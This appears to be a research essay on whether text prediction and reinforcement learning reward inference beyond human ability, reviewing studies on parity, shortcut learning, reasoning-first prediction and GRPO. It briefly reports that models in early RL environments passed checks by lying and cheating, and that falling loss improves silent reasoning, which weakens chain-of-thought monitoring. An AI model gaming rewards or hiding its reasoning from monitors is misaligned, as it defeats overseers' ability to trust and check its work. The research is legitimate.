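For some tasks, the gradient contains almost no information about the answer. *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah, 2017) shows this for a form of the parity task in which any subset of the input bits could be the relevant one. The paper proves that the gradient is nearly the same whichever subset is correct, and that its variation between subsets is inversely proportional to the number of subsets, which is about a billion for 30 bits. In the paper's experiments, networks given around 30 bits did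 no better than guessing after a reasonable amount of training. The proof holds for every network design, so a larger network would not help.

Parity becomes learnable when only a few bits matter. *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (Barak, Edelman and colleagues, 2022) found that many kinds of network could learn it, including when the answer depended on 3 bits out of 50, one of 19,600 possible subsets. The number of training steps grew roughly as a power of the input length, with an exponent proportional to the number of relevant bits. The loss stayed flat for most of training, but the gradient was strengthening the right solution throughout. None of a million repeated runs succeeded very early, as some would have if the networks had been searching at random.

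So a network can sometimes learn a skill without partial rewards, but the difficulty rises steeply with the number of things it has to get right at once. Hash functions are an extreme case, because their designers make sure that a nearly correct guess produces a completely different hash. A million examples of hashed random passwords would add a lot of loss, but the gradient would contain almost no information about how to reduce it.

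### Competing facts and shortcuts

A skill also has to compete for space in the network. Suppose that remembering an obscure person's employer takes 20 parameters and saves 10 bits on one token in 100 billion, while the superhuman skill takes a million parameters. The fact comes up 1,000 times less often than the skill, yet it lowers the loss about 170 times more per parameter. These parameter counts are guesses, but a general method of inference probably needs many more parameters than a single fact, and text contains very many facts.

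Prediction training can also leave a skill unlearned because a simpler rule predicts most of the same tokens. *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* (Bachmann and Nagarajan, 2024) demonstrated this with a path-finding task. Each problem is a star-shaped map, with several arms of equal length leading out from a central point and random numbers labelling the points. The prompt lists the connections in random order, then names the centre and the end of one arm. The model has to write out the path from the centre to that end. The easy way to find the path is to trace the arm back from its end, since only one connection leads into each point.

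Bachmann and Nagarajan trained three models on 200,000 of these problems: a small GPT model starting from scratch, the pretrained GPT-2 large, and Mamba, which has a different design. All three learned to reproduce the training answers. On new maps of the same shape, they did about as well as picking an arm at random, which is right half the time with two arms and a fifth of the time with five.

The models failed because during training they saw the correct earlier points of each path. To predict the third point, for example, a model only needs to look up the connection that starts at the second. This shortcut predicts every point except the first one after the centre. To predict that point, the network has to trace the whole arm back from the goal within one forward pass, and getting only some of the steps right doesn't improve its prediction. When the researchers supplied a random first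 point, the models nearly always followed its arm, whether or not it led to the goal. Even models trained from scratch learned the task when the researchers reversed the answers so that each path began at the goal.

On a map with five arms, a model that uses the shortcut still has a loss of 2.3 bits on one token in every new problem. By the worked estimate, that is enormous pressure, and all of the loss is reducible, yet the models did not learn to look ahead. Loss multiplied by frequency therefore does not reliably predict what training will produce. The experiment may exaggerate the problem for ordinary text, because all the maps in a training set had arms of the same length and the models could memorise the first points. A real corpus would include short paths as well as long ones, and some authors would explain how they found the way.

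### The growing share of the tail

Other considerations suggest a stronger gradient. As a model masters the common skills, rarer ones account for a larger share of the remaining training signal. In the quanta model of Michaud and colleagues, with the exponent α set to 0.35, the millionth most common skill accounts for about one part in 435 million of the reducible loss at the start of training. Once the network has learned every more common skill, the millionth accounts for about one part in 3 million of the reducible loss that remains, a share about 150 times as large.

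But the gradient from the skill's own tokens is no stronger than before, and unpredictable tokens still add noise. The larger share therefore helps very rare skills much less than moderately rare ones, as with the domino effect. Leaving noisy tokens out of the gradient, as Lin and colleagues did, could reduce that noise.

### Small gains on many tokens

Superhuman inference may also matter outside the rare tokens counted in the estimate. A better idea of who is writing, what they know and what they are trying to do could help slightly in predicting a large part of all text. Suppose it saves a thousandth of a bit on one token in ten. The average gain is then 0.0001 bits per token, more than 3,000 times the gain from the one-in-100-million skill. If only 1% of this gain required inference beyond human ability, that part would still be 33 times the gain from the rare skill.

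The gradient from such small errors is also large relative to the loss they add. Suppose a token has even odds and the model gives it a probability of 0.52 instead of 0.50. The error adds about a thousandth of a bit to the expected loss, and the average gradient on the token's score is about 0.02. If the context fully determines the token and the model still gives it even odds, the loss is one bit and the gradient is 0.5. The loss is about 1,000 times larger than in the first case, but the gradient is only about 25 times larger. In a run of 30 trillion tokens, the small error would recur 3 trillion times.

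Inference about writers seems the best case for strong pressure, because it doesn't depend on rare problems and rewards partial progress at every stage. The case is weaker if little of the gain is beyond human ability. Readers infer things about writers too, and models may do better mainly because they have read more. Gradients from different texts must also point in similar directions to accumulate. Those for estimating expertise would, because the estimate could help predict text by millions of writers, but learning one person's odd habits would help almost nowhere else. Nobody seems to have measured how the gains divide between these cases.

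### From easier cases to harder ones

Learning a skill that people have may also provide most of the training for one they lack. In *Learning Compositional Functions with Transformers from Easy-to-Hard Data*, Wang, Nichani and colleagues (2025) studied problems that chain several look-ups together. In one example, the reader learns that John plays quarterback and that the football game is on Sunday, and has to work out which day John plays. The reader has to supply the link between quarterback and football. In the formal version of the problem, the network has to learn such hidden links from examples.

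If all the examples have k steps, any learner of a broad type that can model gradient descent provably needs an amount of data or computation that grows exponentially with k. If the training data also includes shorter chains, the requirement grows only as a power of k, whether the short chains come first or appear alongside the long ones. The network can combine steps in pairs, then combine the pairs, so 64 steps need only seven layers.

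Models trained on prediction can surpass people, as an experiment with random-number generators shows. These generators are programs whose outputs look random but are computed by a fixed rule from a hidden internal state. In *Learning Pseudorandom Numbers with Transformers*, Tao and Barkeshli (2025) trained small models to predict the next output of a family of generators that includes the default in NumPy, a widely used Python library. With a 16-bit hidden state, models trained on a single type of generator predicted almost perfectly after seeing 128 outputs, even when the generator's constants were new to them. No person could do this by reading the numbers, and the known attacks on these generators require some of the constants in advance.

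Without easier cases, training on generators with hidden states of 20 bits or more stalled within the fixed budget. It succeeded when Tao and Barkeshli started from a model trained on smaller generators and made 1% of the early training sequences easy ones, gradually reducing that share to zero.

Ordinary text would provide far less practice than the 16-bit experiments, which used about 540 million tokens and went through them about 24 times. To contain 540 million such tokens, a 30-trillion-token run would need about one token in 55,000 to come from a generator of this kind. The context needed also grows quickly with the size of the generator's state. If the trend continued to the 128-bit state of NumPy's real generator, a model would need to see about 9 quintillion outputs.

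In both studies, easy cases made harder ones learnable, but the harder cases still had to be in the training data. Neither study shows a skill extending far beyond its training examples without help. For text, this suggests that among problems beyond human ability, a model is most likely to learn those just past it, provided that the text contains their answers and that solving them takes steps the model has already learned from easier problems.

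### Changing the training text

Developers can make useful skills more common in the training text by choosing what goes into it. Meta's 2024 report on Llama 3 gives a mixture of roughly 25% mathematics and reasoning and 17% code. Microsoft's phi-4, from the end of that year, drew about 40% of its training tokens from synthetic text, most of it written by other models. Hugging Face changed the mixture while training SmolLM3, released in 2025, raising code from 12% to 24% and mathematics from 3% to 13% over three stages. It then trained the model on 35 billion tokens of reasoning written by other models, going through them four times for a total of about 140 billion.

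If a skill comes up only in mathematics, raising the share of mathematics in the text from 3% to 13% makes the skill about 4.3 times as common. By the signal-to-noise formula, this has the same effect as using about 19 times as much text, as long as the added mathematics doesn't also add noise to the same parameters.

Selecting textbooks and synthetic reasoning as training data mostly strengthens the pressure toward skills that someone has already demonstrated. Textbooks contain steps that people can follow, and synthetic reasoning contains steps that an existing model could take. Both supply easier cases that a harder skill can build on. The pressure to exceed human ability must still come from text that records an answer nobody could have worked out, and adding more textbooks makes such text a smaller share of the training data.

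## How much does reasoning first improve prediction?

If a model's loss includes many bits from inferences that don't fit in one forward pass, letting it reason in writing before each prediction should lower that loss. Several teams have trained models to do this since 2024 and report modest gains, mostly on uncertain tokens in mathematical text. Nobody has a good measurement of the gain on ordinary prose.

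A model produces this written reasoning, which the researchers call a thought, from the context alone, so any loss the thought removes was reducible. The loss that remains may also be reducible, because a thought can fail to help either when the next token is random or when the model reasons badly or stops too soon.

### Short thoughts after every token

Zelikman, Harik and colleagues (2024) tried this on web text in *Quiet-STaR*, starting from the base model Mistral 7B. After every token of a passage, the model writes several thoughts, each about a dozen tokens long. A small extra network then decides how much weight to give the prediction made after the thought and how much to give the ordinary one. Each thought earns a reward:

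reward = log-probability of the next few true tokens after this thought − average for the thoughts tried at the same point

Training makes thoughts with a positive reward more likely. The reward covers several tokens because a thought is more likely to help with the gist of what follows than with the exact next word.

On average, the thoughts hardly improved prediction. They didn't affect most tokens, but they made a small fraction of hard tokens much easier to predict. In the example that Zelikman and colleagues examined, thoughts seemed to help most where the model had to recall something relevant, such as the name of a theorem or the start of the next step in a proof. In another passage, about magnesium nitride, the model's thought was part of the reaction's equation, which any chemistry student could have written. This thought helped the model predict that the compound forms "by heating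 the metal".

A gain can be too small to notice in the average loss and still be much larger than the gain from a rare skill. If thoughts saved 3 bits on one token in 1,000, the average loss would fall by only 0.003 bits per token, but that is 100,000 times the gain from a skill that saves 3 bits on one token in 100 million. *Quiet-STaR* is therefore weak evidence against gains from rare inferences, and its thoughts of a dozen tokens leave little room for long inferences.

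### Rewards for guessing the exact token

In *Reinforcement Pre-Training*, researchers at Microsoft and two Chinese universities took a 14-billion-parameter model that could already reason in writing and let it reason more before predicting. At each chosen position in a text, the model wrote eight chains of reasoning, each ending in a guess about what comes next. A guess earned a reward of 1 if it matched the text exactly and 0 otherwise.

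The text came from 4,428 competition mathematics problems with their solutions. The researchers used a smaller model to find the tokens with high entropy and trained only on those. They also tested only on uncertain tokens, sorted by the entropy of the original model's direct prediction:

| Tokens tested | Direct guess | Reasoning first, before training | Reasoning first, after training |
|---|---|---|---|
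| Entropy above 0.5 | 41.6% right | 3.3% | 45.1% |
| Entropy above 1.0 | 29.5% right | 1.7% | 33.6% |
| Entropy above 1.5 | 20.4% right | 1.4% | 23.8% |

Before this training, reasoning made the model's predictions far worse, even though it helped the same model solve mathematics problems well. Predicting what someone else wrote next evidently takes a different skill from solving a problem.

After training, reasoning raised accuracy by 3 to 4 points. This gain equals about 6% of the tokens that the direct guess missed in the broadest group, but only 4% in the most uncertain one. We might expect the opposite if the most uncertain tokens were mostly hard inferences. One of the model's thoughts suggests why reasoning helps less there. A text about the length of vectors reaches the words "we can go over some", and the model considers "examples", "steps" and "methods", but it can't work out from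 the mathematics which of these the author chose.

The comparison also doesn't control for familiarity with the text. The model that guessed directly had no further training on these solutions, so part of the gain may come from learning how competition solutions are usually written.

Tang, Fang and colleagues (2026) made a better comparison in *Is Next-Chunk Reasoning RL Really Better than SFT?* They applied the same method to a 30-billion-parameter model, using solutions from a mathematics forum. They then picked 2,048 tokens at random from the most uncertain fifth and tested each saved version of the model on them with and without reasoning. Accuracy with reasoning rose from 29% to 55% during training, while accuracy without it stayed around 48%.

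Reasoning raised accuracy on these tokens by about 7 points. Tang and colleagues conclude that high entropy does not identify tokens that need reasoning, since the model got nearly half of them right without any. The model still got 45% wrong after reasoning. Some of those tokens may need better inference than the model is capable of, but at many of them the text could probably have continued in several reasonable ways.

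Filtering for uncertain tokens inflates the average gain. If the other four-fifths of the tokens gained nothing, a gain of 7 points on the most uncertain fifth would be 1.4 points over the whole text. Confident predictions have little room to improve. *Reinforcement Mid-Training* (2025) describes a method based on this difference, which applies reinforcement learning to a small set of selected tokens and ordinary prediction to the low-entropy majority.

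This reward also produced shallow reasoning. During training, the model's thoughts became shorter and settled into a few templates that completed the nearest phrase. When Tang and colleagues changed the training to keep the thoughts long and varied, the model did slightly worse on later mathematics tests.

Ordinary next-token training on the same solutions, mixed with long worked examples of reasoning, led to better results than rewarded guessing and used less than a sixtieth of the computation. After an identical final stage of reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, the ordinary method averaged 67.4% on six sets of competition problems, against 64.2% for rewarded guessing. Adding rewarded guessing to ordinary training brought no further gain. For this text, at least, the model learned most of what was useful by predicting the tokens directly.

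### Rewards for a better probability

A reward of 1 or 0 ignores most partial progress. If a thought raises the probability of the right token from 0.1% to 10%, the guess will still usually be wrong and earn nothing, although the loss on that token has fallen by 6.6 bits. Hatamizadeh, Akter and colleagues (2025), mostly at the chip company NVIDIA, reward the fall in loss itself in *RLP*:

reward = log-probability of the true token after the thought − log-probability without the thought

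The second term comes from a copy of the model that lags slightly behind it. If the token has a probability of 1/8 without the thought and 1/2 with it, the reward is 2 bits. Averaged over the tokens that could come next, the reward equals the reduction in cross-entropy loss, so this method directly measures how much reasoning helps prediction.

Log loss also penalises false confidence. Suppose an author is equally likely to write "steps" or "examples". A model that answers directly gives each word a probability of 1/2, for a loss of 1 bit. If the model reasons first, settles on one of the words and gives it 90% and the other 10%, it will be right half the time. Its loss is 0.15 bits when it is right and 3.32 bits when it is wrong, an average of 1.74. Reasoning has increased the loss, although the accuracy of the model's best guess is still 50%. A gain in accuracy, such as the one in *Reinforcement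 Pre-Training*, therefore doesn't guarantee a lower loss.

Averaging the probabilities from many thoughts would fix this. If half the thoughts favour one word and half favour the other, the average is 1/2 for each and the loss returns to 1 bit. Hatamizadeh and colleagues prove that the expected loss after a single thought is never lower than the loss of this averaged prediction, so tests with one thought per token understate how much reasoning can improve prediction.

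They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base, a model with 1.7 billion parameters, on one randomly chosen token per document, with no filter for hard tokens. They then measured its loss on two kinds of text:

| Text | Loss before (nats per token) | Loss after | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-CrossThink, reasoning questions with answers | 1.06 | 0.86 | 0.20 (19%) |
| WikiText-103, Wikipedia articles | 1.77 | 1.50 | 0.27 (15%) |

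These gains are much larger than the others, and the gain in nats is larger on Wikipedia than on the reasoning questions. Taken at face value, they would mean that reasoning first could remove a large share of a small model's loss on general text. For comparison, the Chinchilla refit predicts that making a 1.7-billion-parameter model infinitely large would reduce its loss by about 0.30 nats per token, though that figure is for different text and a different tokenizer.

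However, Hatamizadeh and colleagues don't make clear whether the trained model wrote thoughts during this test. If it didn't, the figures measure an improvement in ordinary prediction. They also don't give the loss of a model that received the same amount of ordinary training instead, so we can't tell how much of the reduction came from reasoning. Nor do they report which tokens the model predicted better.

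In their sample thought about ordinary prose, the text is a news item on a school ornament contest that breaks off at "The four winning classes will". The model writes that the next words will probably give a detail, such as what the classes receive, and that the tone should stay neutral. This forecast is sensible, but any reader could make it.

A model trained with this reward could in principle learn to infer things that no person could, because the reward favors any thought that makes the true text more likely, whether or not a person could have written it. The obstacle is the amount of compute required. With 16 thoughts of up to 2,048 tokens each, the model may write more than 32,000 tokens to learn from one token of text. In the shorter runs, of 200 steps, it learned from about 100,000 tokens, so a skill that comes up once in 100 million tokens would have had roughly a one-in-1,000 chance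 of appearing at all. Ordinary pretraining allows much less reasoning at each token but covers trillions of tokens.

### Adding thoughts to the training text

Having another model write the thoughts in advance takes less compute. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) at Microsoft did this in *Thinking Augmented Pre-training*. They asked an existing model to explain each document as an expert would, put the explanation after the document, and trained new models on the combined text with the ordinary next-token loss. Their motivating example is the token "890", the answer to a problem that requires polynomial division, the remainder theorem and reasoning about divisors. A small model can memorise this answer but has little chance of computing it in a single step.

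One study trained two models with 8 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each, one on documents alone and the other on documents with an explanation after each. The model trained with explanations scored 50.1% on GSM8K, against 19.2% for the other, and 21.8% on MATH, against 9.1%. It needed about a third as many tokens to reach the same level of performance. Its training loss was also much lower, but the two losses aren't comparable because the explanations may be easier to predict than web pages. Since each explanation comes after its document, the model can't use it to predict that document.

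The explanations were longest for subjects such as mathematics and physics. Documents rated as requiring advanced reasoning got explanations about 50% longer than those rated as requiring none. Length is a rough guide to where there is something to work out, but even documents rated as requiring no reasoning got long explanations.

*Self-Improving Training & Thinking* (2026) describes a variant that inserts the thoughts within the text, where they could help predict what comes next. But the model that writes each thought is given the whole passage, including what follows. The thought can therefore reveal later text, so a lower loss on the following tokens would not show that they could have been inferred from the text before them.

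### Web prose compared with mathematics

Only Zelikman and colleagues ran nearly the same training on both kinds of text. They used OpenWebMath, a collection of technical web pages, and C4, a general collection. They report the comparison as scores on two sets of questions, not as losses:

| Training text | GSM8K (school mathematics) | CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge) |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 5.9% | 36.3% |
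| General web pages | 8.1% | 42.6% |
| Technical web pages | 10.9% | 47.2% |

Mathematical pages helped more with everyday questions as well as with mathematics problems. The gain on everyday questions is more informative because those questions have little to do with the pages' subject matter. It fits the researchers' expectation that technical text contains more tokens that thinking helps predict, which gives the model more practice at thinking.

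Hatamizadeh and colleagues found no such gap. Training on questions and answers taken from web pages raised their model's average score on mathematics and science tests from 34.2% to 42.1%, compared with 41.4% after training on competition mathematics. But these questions and answers are more like an exam than a typical web page. A model can also learn a general habit of reasoning from text on which reasoning lowers the loss only slightly, so test scores are a poor measure of how much of the loss reasoning could remove.

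The gains on mathematics give some idea of how much reasoning could reduce the loss on prose. Competition solutions contain about as much inference as any human writing, and reasoning first improved prediction by 7 points on the most uncertain fifth of their tokens. Ordinary prose has fewer long derivations and more places where the writer could continue in several ways, so these models would probably gain less on it. The Wikipedia result suggests the opposite, and a proper control could show whether this estimate should change.

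These results don't set an upper limit on how much a better reasoner could improve prediction. The models were small by current standards, and their reasoning may fail to predict the result of an experiment only because they know too little chemistry. The exact-token reward also gives no credit for correct inferences that the author worded differently. *Reinforcement Learning on Pre-Training Data* (2025) partly addresses this by rewarding reasoning that predicts the next segment of text, as judged by another model.

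### How much inference fits in one forward pass?

In nearly all pretraining, models still predict text without writing out any reasoning first, so training pushes them to predict better within the limited number of steps in a single forward pass. Redwood Research's *An operationalization of opaque serial depth* proposes measuring this limit by the length of the longest chain of computation that doesn't pass through readable text.

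A network can learn to skip some of the written steps. *Fast Quiet-STaR* (2025) describes a training schedule that starts with written thoughts and ends with ordinary next-token prediction, so the model has to keep the benefit of the thoughts without writing them out.

Researchers measure how much a model can work out without intermediate text by asking it to answer immediately. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI-safety researcher, did this with easy mathematics problems in *Measuring no CoT math time horizon (single forward pass)*, where "CoT" stands for chain of thought. A model's time horizon is four minutes if it solves half of the problems that typically take a person four minutes.

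Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* extends this to 43 sets of tasks in different fields. Depending on the field, the horizon without written reasoning doubled every 246 to 387 days. An earlier study by Kwa and colleagues found a doubling time of 182 days for software tasks on which models could write out their reasoning. At these rates, the horizon grows by a factor of 1.9 to 2.8 a year without written reasoning and by a factor of 4 with it.

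The two trends separated after GPT-4. According to Redwood Research, most of the improvement since then has come from written reasoning rather than from more reasoning within a forward pass. This fits the view that much of a model's useful thinking happens in the text it writes. Still, reasoning within a forward pass is also improving substantially, with a doubling every year or so.

The tests include some factual recall questions, so a longer horizon partly reflects better memory. Ability within one pass is also very uneven. A commenter on the study reports that GPT-5.5 could not reliably count down from a number below 100 while replacing every multiple of 7 with another word, a task that a careful child could do.

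### Lower loss and silent reasoning

In November 2026, Wang, Low and colleagues at OpenAI reported in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* that models reason better without written steps when their base models have lower perplexity, the measure of loss that Shlegeris and colleagues used for people. Some changes to the network's design also improve this ability. A December forum post by the user draganover, *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, collects further evidence of a strong correlation between perplexity and reasoning without written steps.

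This is some of the best evidence that text prediction pressures models to get better at inference. As their loss fell, models also got better at solving unfamiliar problems immediately, as we would expect if part of the remaining loss comes from tokens that a better reasoner would predict. Loss could have fallen without this improvement if models had only learned more names, dates and turns of phrase.

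The correlation between loss and test scores doesn't show how much of the fall in loss comes from better inference. A bigger network stores more facts and can also compute more in one pass, so size could improve both measures even if better inference contributed very little to the fall in loss. Developers have also been adding mathematics, code and synthetic reasoning to the training text, which gives models direct practice at the skills tested. To separate these causes, researchers could compare networks of the same design and size that reached different losses on the same mixture of text.

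The time horizons can show at most that models work faster than people, not that they make inferences people can't, because every task comes with an estimate of how long a person takes to do it. Testing for such inferences would require questions with known answers that experts can't work out however long they take, such as how a surprising experiment turned out. If models with lower loss did better on those questions, and memorization couldn't explain it, that would be evidence of training pressure toward inferences beyond human reach.

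## How does reinforcement learning reward reasoning beyond the authors?

Text prediction rewards an inference beyond human ability only where a page records something its author couldn't have worked out. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which developers now add after pretraining, needs only a problem whose answer a program can check. The model writes its own reasoning and an answer, and the program compares the answer with a known one, runs tests on the model's code, or verifies its proof line by line. Any reasoning that leads to a right answer earns the reward, even if no person could have produced it.

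### One update on eight attempts

In a common method called group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the model attempts the same problem several times. An attempt gets a reward of 1 if its answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the 80/20 Rule*, give the formula that compares each attempt with the rest of its group:

advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

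Suppose two of eight attempts succeed. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so each success has an advantage of 0.75 ÷ 0.433, or 1.73. Each failure has an advantage of −0.58. The training program then changes the parameters in proportion to the sum, over all eight attempts, of

advantage × gradient of the log-probability of the attempt

When an attempt succeeds, the update is the same as in text prediction, except that the model trains on its own attempt instead of an author's text. If the attempt fails, the update's sign flips, which makes the attempt less likely.

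In a hypothetical case, all eight attempts open with "We can", and the model then gives "factor" and "expand" a probability of 1/2 each. Four attempts use each word, and both successes come after "factor". The advantages of the factoring attempts add up to 2.31 and those of the expanding attempts to −2.31. The factoring attempts raise the score of "factor" by 2.31 × 1/2, before scaling by the learning rate. The four failed expanding attempts raise it by the same amount. The net effect on the probability of "We can" is zero, because all eight attempts share those words and their advantages sum to zero.

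The attempts also differ in many ways after the choice between "factor" and "expand". Training makes chance phrases in the two successful attempts more likely, along with any mistakes that didn't spoil the answer. These accidental effects cancel out only over many attempts.

If all the attempts in a group fail or all succeed, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. If the model solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts, only about one in 125 groups of eight contains a success. The formula gives a success more weight when there are fewer in the group. A lone success among eight attempts has an advantage of 2.65, while each of seven successes has an advantage of 0.38.

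### What replaces the author

Reinforcement learning maximises the chance that the model's own attempt is right:

expected reward = sum, over all possible attempts, of (probability that the model writes the attempt) × (1 if it is right, 0 if not)

The reward in reinforcement learning does not depend on p, the authors' distribution in the formula for the loss. In the chess position where 40% of players find the best move, a network rewarded for winning does best by always playing it. If there is an even stronger move that no player has ever considered, the reward favours that move instead. Likewise, a model rewarded for correct answers gains by never making the mistakes that a text predictor has to predict.

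Most of the open choices that dominate the loss on text, such as variable names and sentence openings, also no longer matter. Methods that reward a model for guessing the next words of a text, such as *Reinforcement Pre-Training*, lack this advantage because an author's wording is still the target.

People's abilities still affect the result indirectly. Human text shaped the base model that produces the attempts, and people choose the problems and write the checkers. GRPO also penalises the model for drifting from its starting point, though Wang and colleagues used a variant called DAPO that omits this penalty. Training rewards any output that passes the checker, and the AI-safety researcher Steven Byrnes notes in *Foom & Doom 2* (June 2025) that models succeeded in some early training environments by lying and cheating.

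Reinforcement learning can improve a skill only if the model already succeeds at some of the problems that need it. A developer could easily reward a model for finding the prime factors of a 617-digit number, an objective beyond human ability, because a checker can confirm the factors with one multiplication. But no attempt would ever succeed, so every advantage would be zero and the reward would provide no gradient toward the objective.

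### At most one bit per attempt

A pass-or-fail result conveys little information. If the model succeeds with probability s, the result of one attempt carries on average

s log 1/s + (1 − s) log 1/(1 − s)

bits, with base-2 logarithms. This is the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability s, and it is at most 1 bit. An attempt, meanwhile, can run to thousands of tokens.

| Success rate | Information per attempt | Per token, for attempts of 10,000 tokens |
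|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 1 bit | 0.0001 bits |
| 1 in 4 | 0.81 bits | 0.00008 bits |
| 1 in 100 | 0.081 bits | 0.000008 bits |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.011 bits | 0.000001 bits |

At a success rate of one in 1,000, a success provides about 10 bits of information, but each of the 999 failures provides only 0.0014 bits because failure was expected.

*The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025), by Toby Ord of the University of Oxford, argues that reinforcement learning gives a model far less information per token than pretraining does. In pretraining, a token of text provides at most 16 bits when the model knows nothing, and about 3 bits for most of the training. DeepSeek's first reasoning model, R1, used about 12,000 tokens on each competition mathematics problem. Reinforcement learning on attempts of that length provides less than one bit per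 10,000 tokens, or at least 30,000 times less per token than pretraining. Ord guesses that attempts at software tasks that take a person an hour or two run to a million tokens, which would make the difference about 3 million times. Overall, he estimates that reinforcement learning provides 1,000 to 1,000,000 times less information per hour of training.

Ord checks the 3-bit figure against the size of GPT-4, assuming 10 trillion training tokens and about a trillion parameters that hold some 30 bits each, which gives 3 bits of storage per token. The match is probably a coincidence. Tan, Du and Feng (2026), in *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, trained a small model on random tokens and found that it could store about 4 bits per parameter, which would reduce GPT-4's capacity to 0.4 bits per token. Most of the 3 bits is also irreducible loss, which does little to help a model predict anything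 else. If only 0.15 bits per token are reducible, the gap for attempts of 10,000 tokens falls from 30,000 to about 1,500, which is still large.

In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Ord compares published scores of OpenAI's reasoning models. Letting a model use 100 times more computation when it answers typically brought the same gain as using 10,000 times more computation for reinforcement learning. Developers could afford such large increases in reinforcement learning at first because they started from very little.

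### Few bits, but about the right thing

According to Beren Millidge's *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026), reinforcement learning can produce strong gains in as few as ten training steps, and a few hundred to a few thousand steps can take a model from barely managing a task to near-perfect performance. The inefficiency argument appears to predict that it should barely work. Millidge had agreed with Ord's reasoning but came to think that it leaves out what the information is about. Most of the information in text concerns wording and facts unrelated to a given task, while the reward carries very little information, all of it about success at that task.

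Ord similarly conceded in the original essay that whether an attempt succeeded is nearly always relevant to the task, while much of the text on the internet, such as the exact wording of a hasty comment, is of little value. Partial credit could also provide more information per attempt, though Ord doubts that a model could extract more than a few useful bits from it.

Millidge supports this account by pointing out that training a model to predict its own successful attempts works worse than reinforcement learning, even though it provides a target at every token and so, by a simple count of bits, should work far better. The update formula suggests why. For a single problem, both methods push the model in the same direction on average. But in the "factor" example, predicting the two successes would also reinforce the incidental phrase "We can", because there are no failures to cancel it, and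 every such phrase adds noise.

Reinforcement learning can provide more information per token than ordinary text when the ability is rare. Text provides 0.00000003 bits per token about the one-in-100-million skill from the worked estimate. If a developer has problems that require this skill and the model solves a quarter of them in attempts of 10,000 tokens, the results provide up to 0.00008 bits per token, about 2,700 times as much as text. Even at a success rate of one in 1,000, they provide up to 38 times as much. These are upper limits because the model can't learn from one result which of its 10,000 tokens made the difference. They also apply only if somebody has collected suitable problems and the model already succeeds occasionally.

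Measurements support the claim that a few bits can be enough. Tan and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, on three-digit addition, either to predict the correct answers or using GRPO with eight attempts per problem. In both cases they changed only a small set of added parameters. Accuracy rose from 77% to about 94% with both methods, but the model trained on the answers stored about 193 bits specific to its 2,000 training examples, while the GRPO model stored about 57.

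*Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) used reinforcement learning to bring a Qwen2.5 model with 8 billion parameters to 91% on GSM8K while training only 13 parameters, which take up 26 bytes. Training on worked examples needed updates 100 to 1,000 times larger to reach the same score. The methods of school mathematics don't fit in 26 bytes, so the model must have learned nearly all of them already. The result shows how little information it can take to make a model use what it has already learned, but it is much weaker evidence about abilities that no author had.

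Tan and colleagues also found that so few bits weren't enough to teach a model secrets planted in the training data, such as a random two-digit code for a made-up user. The model trained on the answers stored 92% of the information in the two-digit codes, while the GRPO model stored none. The GRPO model made 1,536 attempts at each of the most common codes, and at most 10 of the 1,536 were right. Reinforcement learning can only reinforce an answer that the model has produced, whereas training on text can teach it one that it would never have guessed. But when an attempt is rewarded, the whole answer is reinforced, and it may contain far more than one bit.

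Ord thinks reinforcement learning succeeds because it builds depth rather than breadth. DeepMind's programs for Atari games and Go learned one game at a time and passed the human range "without even a kink in the learning curve", but their skill hardly transferred. A program that was superhuman at Go couldn't play noughts and crosses. Ord expects models that learn from human text to improve more easily toward the human range than beyond it. If this is right, reinforcement learning pushes models toward superhuman reasoning much more strongly in the subjects that developers choose to train than in others.

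Millidge thinks text prediction doesn't transfer far either, and only seems to because its training text covers so many tasks. Millidge also agrees that reinforcement learning depends on a strong base model. Reinforcement learning can change a model only slightly, so developers first train the model on text that resembles the target task, until it succeeds often enough for rewards to be informative.

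### Updating only the uncertain tokens

If much of an attempt is routine, most of its tokens should contribute little to learning. Wang and colleagues, mostly at Alibaba, tested this in *Beyond the 80/20 Rule*. They first had Qwen3-8B write more than a million tokens of reasoning about problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition, and measured the entropy of its prediction at each token. Just over half the tokens had an entropy below 0.01. Only a fifth were above 0.672, which is about the uncertainty of a 60–40 choice between two tokens if the unit is nats.

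The most uncertain tokens were often words that set the direction of an argument, such as "wait", "however", "suppose" and "since". The least uncertain were mostly word endings, bits of code and parts of formulas. The choice of "however" may be a matter of style in an author's text, but in a model's own reasoning it can determine whether the model goes back and checks a step.

The researchers then trained three base models with DAPO on about 17,000 mathematics problems, once with all tokens and once with only the highest-entropy fifth of tokens in each batch. The other tokens stayed in the attempts but contributed nothing to the gradient. The table shows accuracy over 16 attempts per problem.

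| Base model | Tokens updated | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | Average of six benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | all | 33.3% | 25.4% | 53.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | top fifth | 34.6% | 26.3% | 54.2% |
| Qwen3-14B | all | 45.2% | 38.1% | 61.4% |
| Qwen3-14B | top fifth | 50.4% | 42.9% | 64.4% |
| Qwen3-32B | all | 55.8% | 45.6% | 66.6% |
| Qwen3-32B | top fifth | 63.5% | 56.7% | 70.7% |

Training the 8B model on only the other four-fifths sharply reduced its performance. Training on the top tenth instead of the top fifth made little difference for the 8B model and slightly hurt the two larger models. The 32B model trained on the top fifth also did better on programming problems, although its training data was mostly mathematics.

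This result follows partly from the update formula, because tokens the model is already sure of add little to the gradient, as in text prediction. In a successful attempt with an advantage of 1.73, the push on a token's score is 0.87 if the model gave the token a probability of 50%, and 0.017 if it gave 99%. *IIB-LPO* (2026) reports that the 20% of updates with the greatest impact fell mainly on high-entropy tokens, which tend to produce larger gradients.

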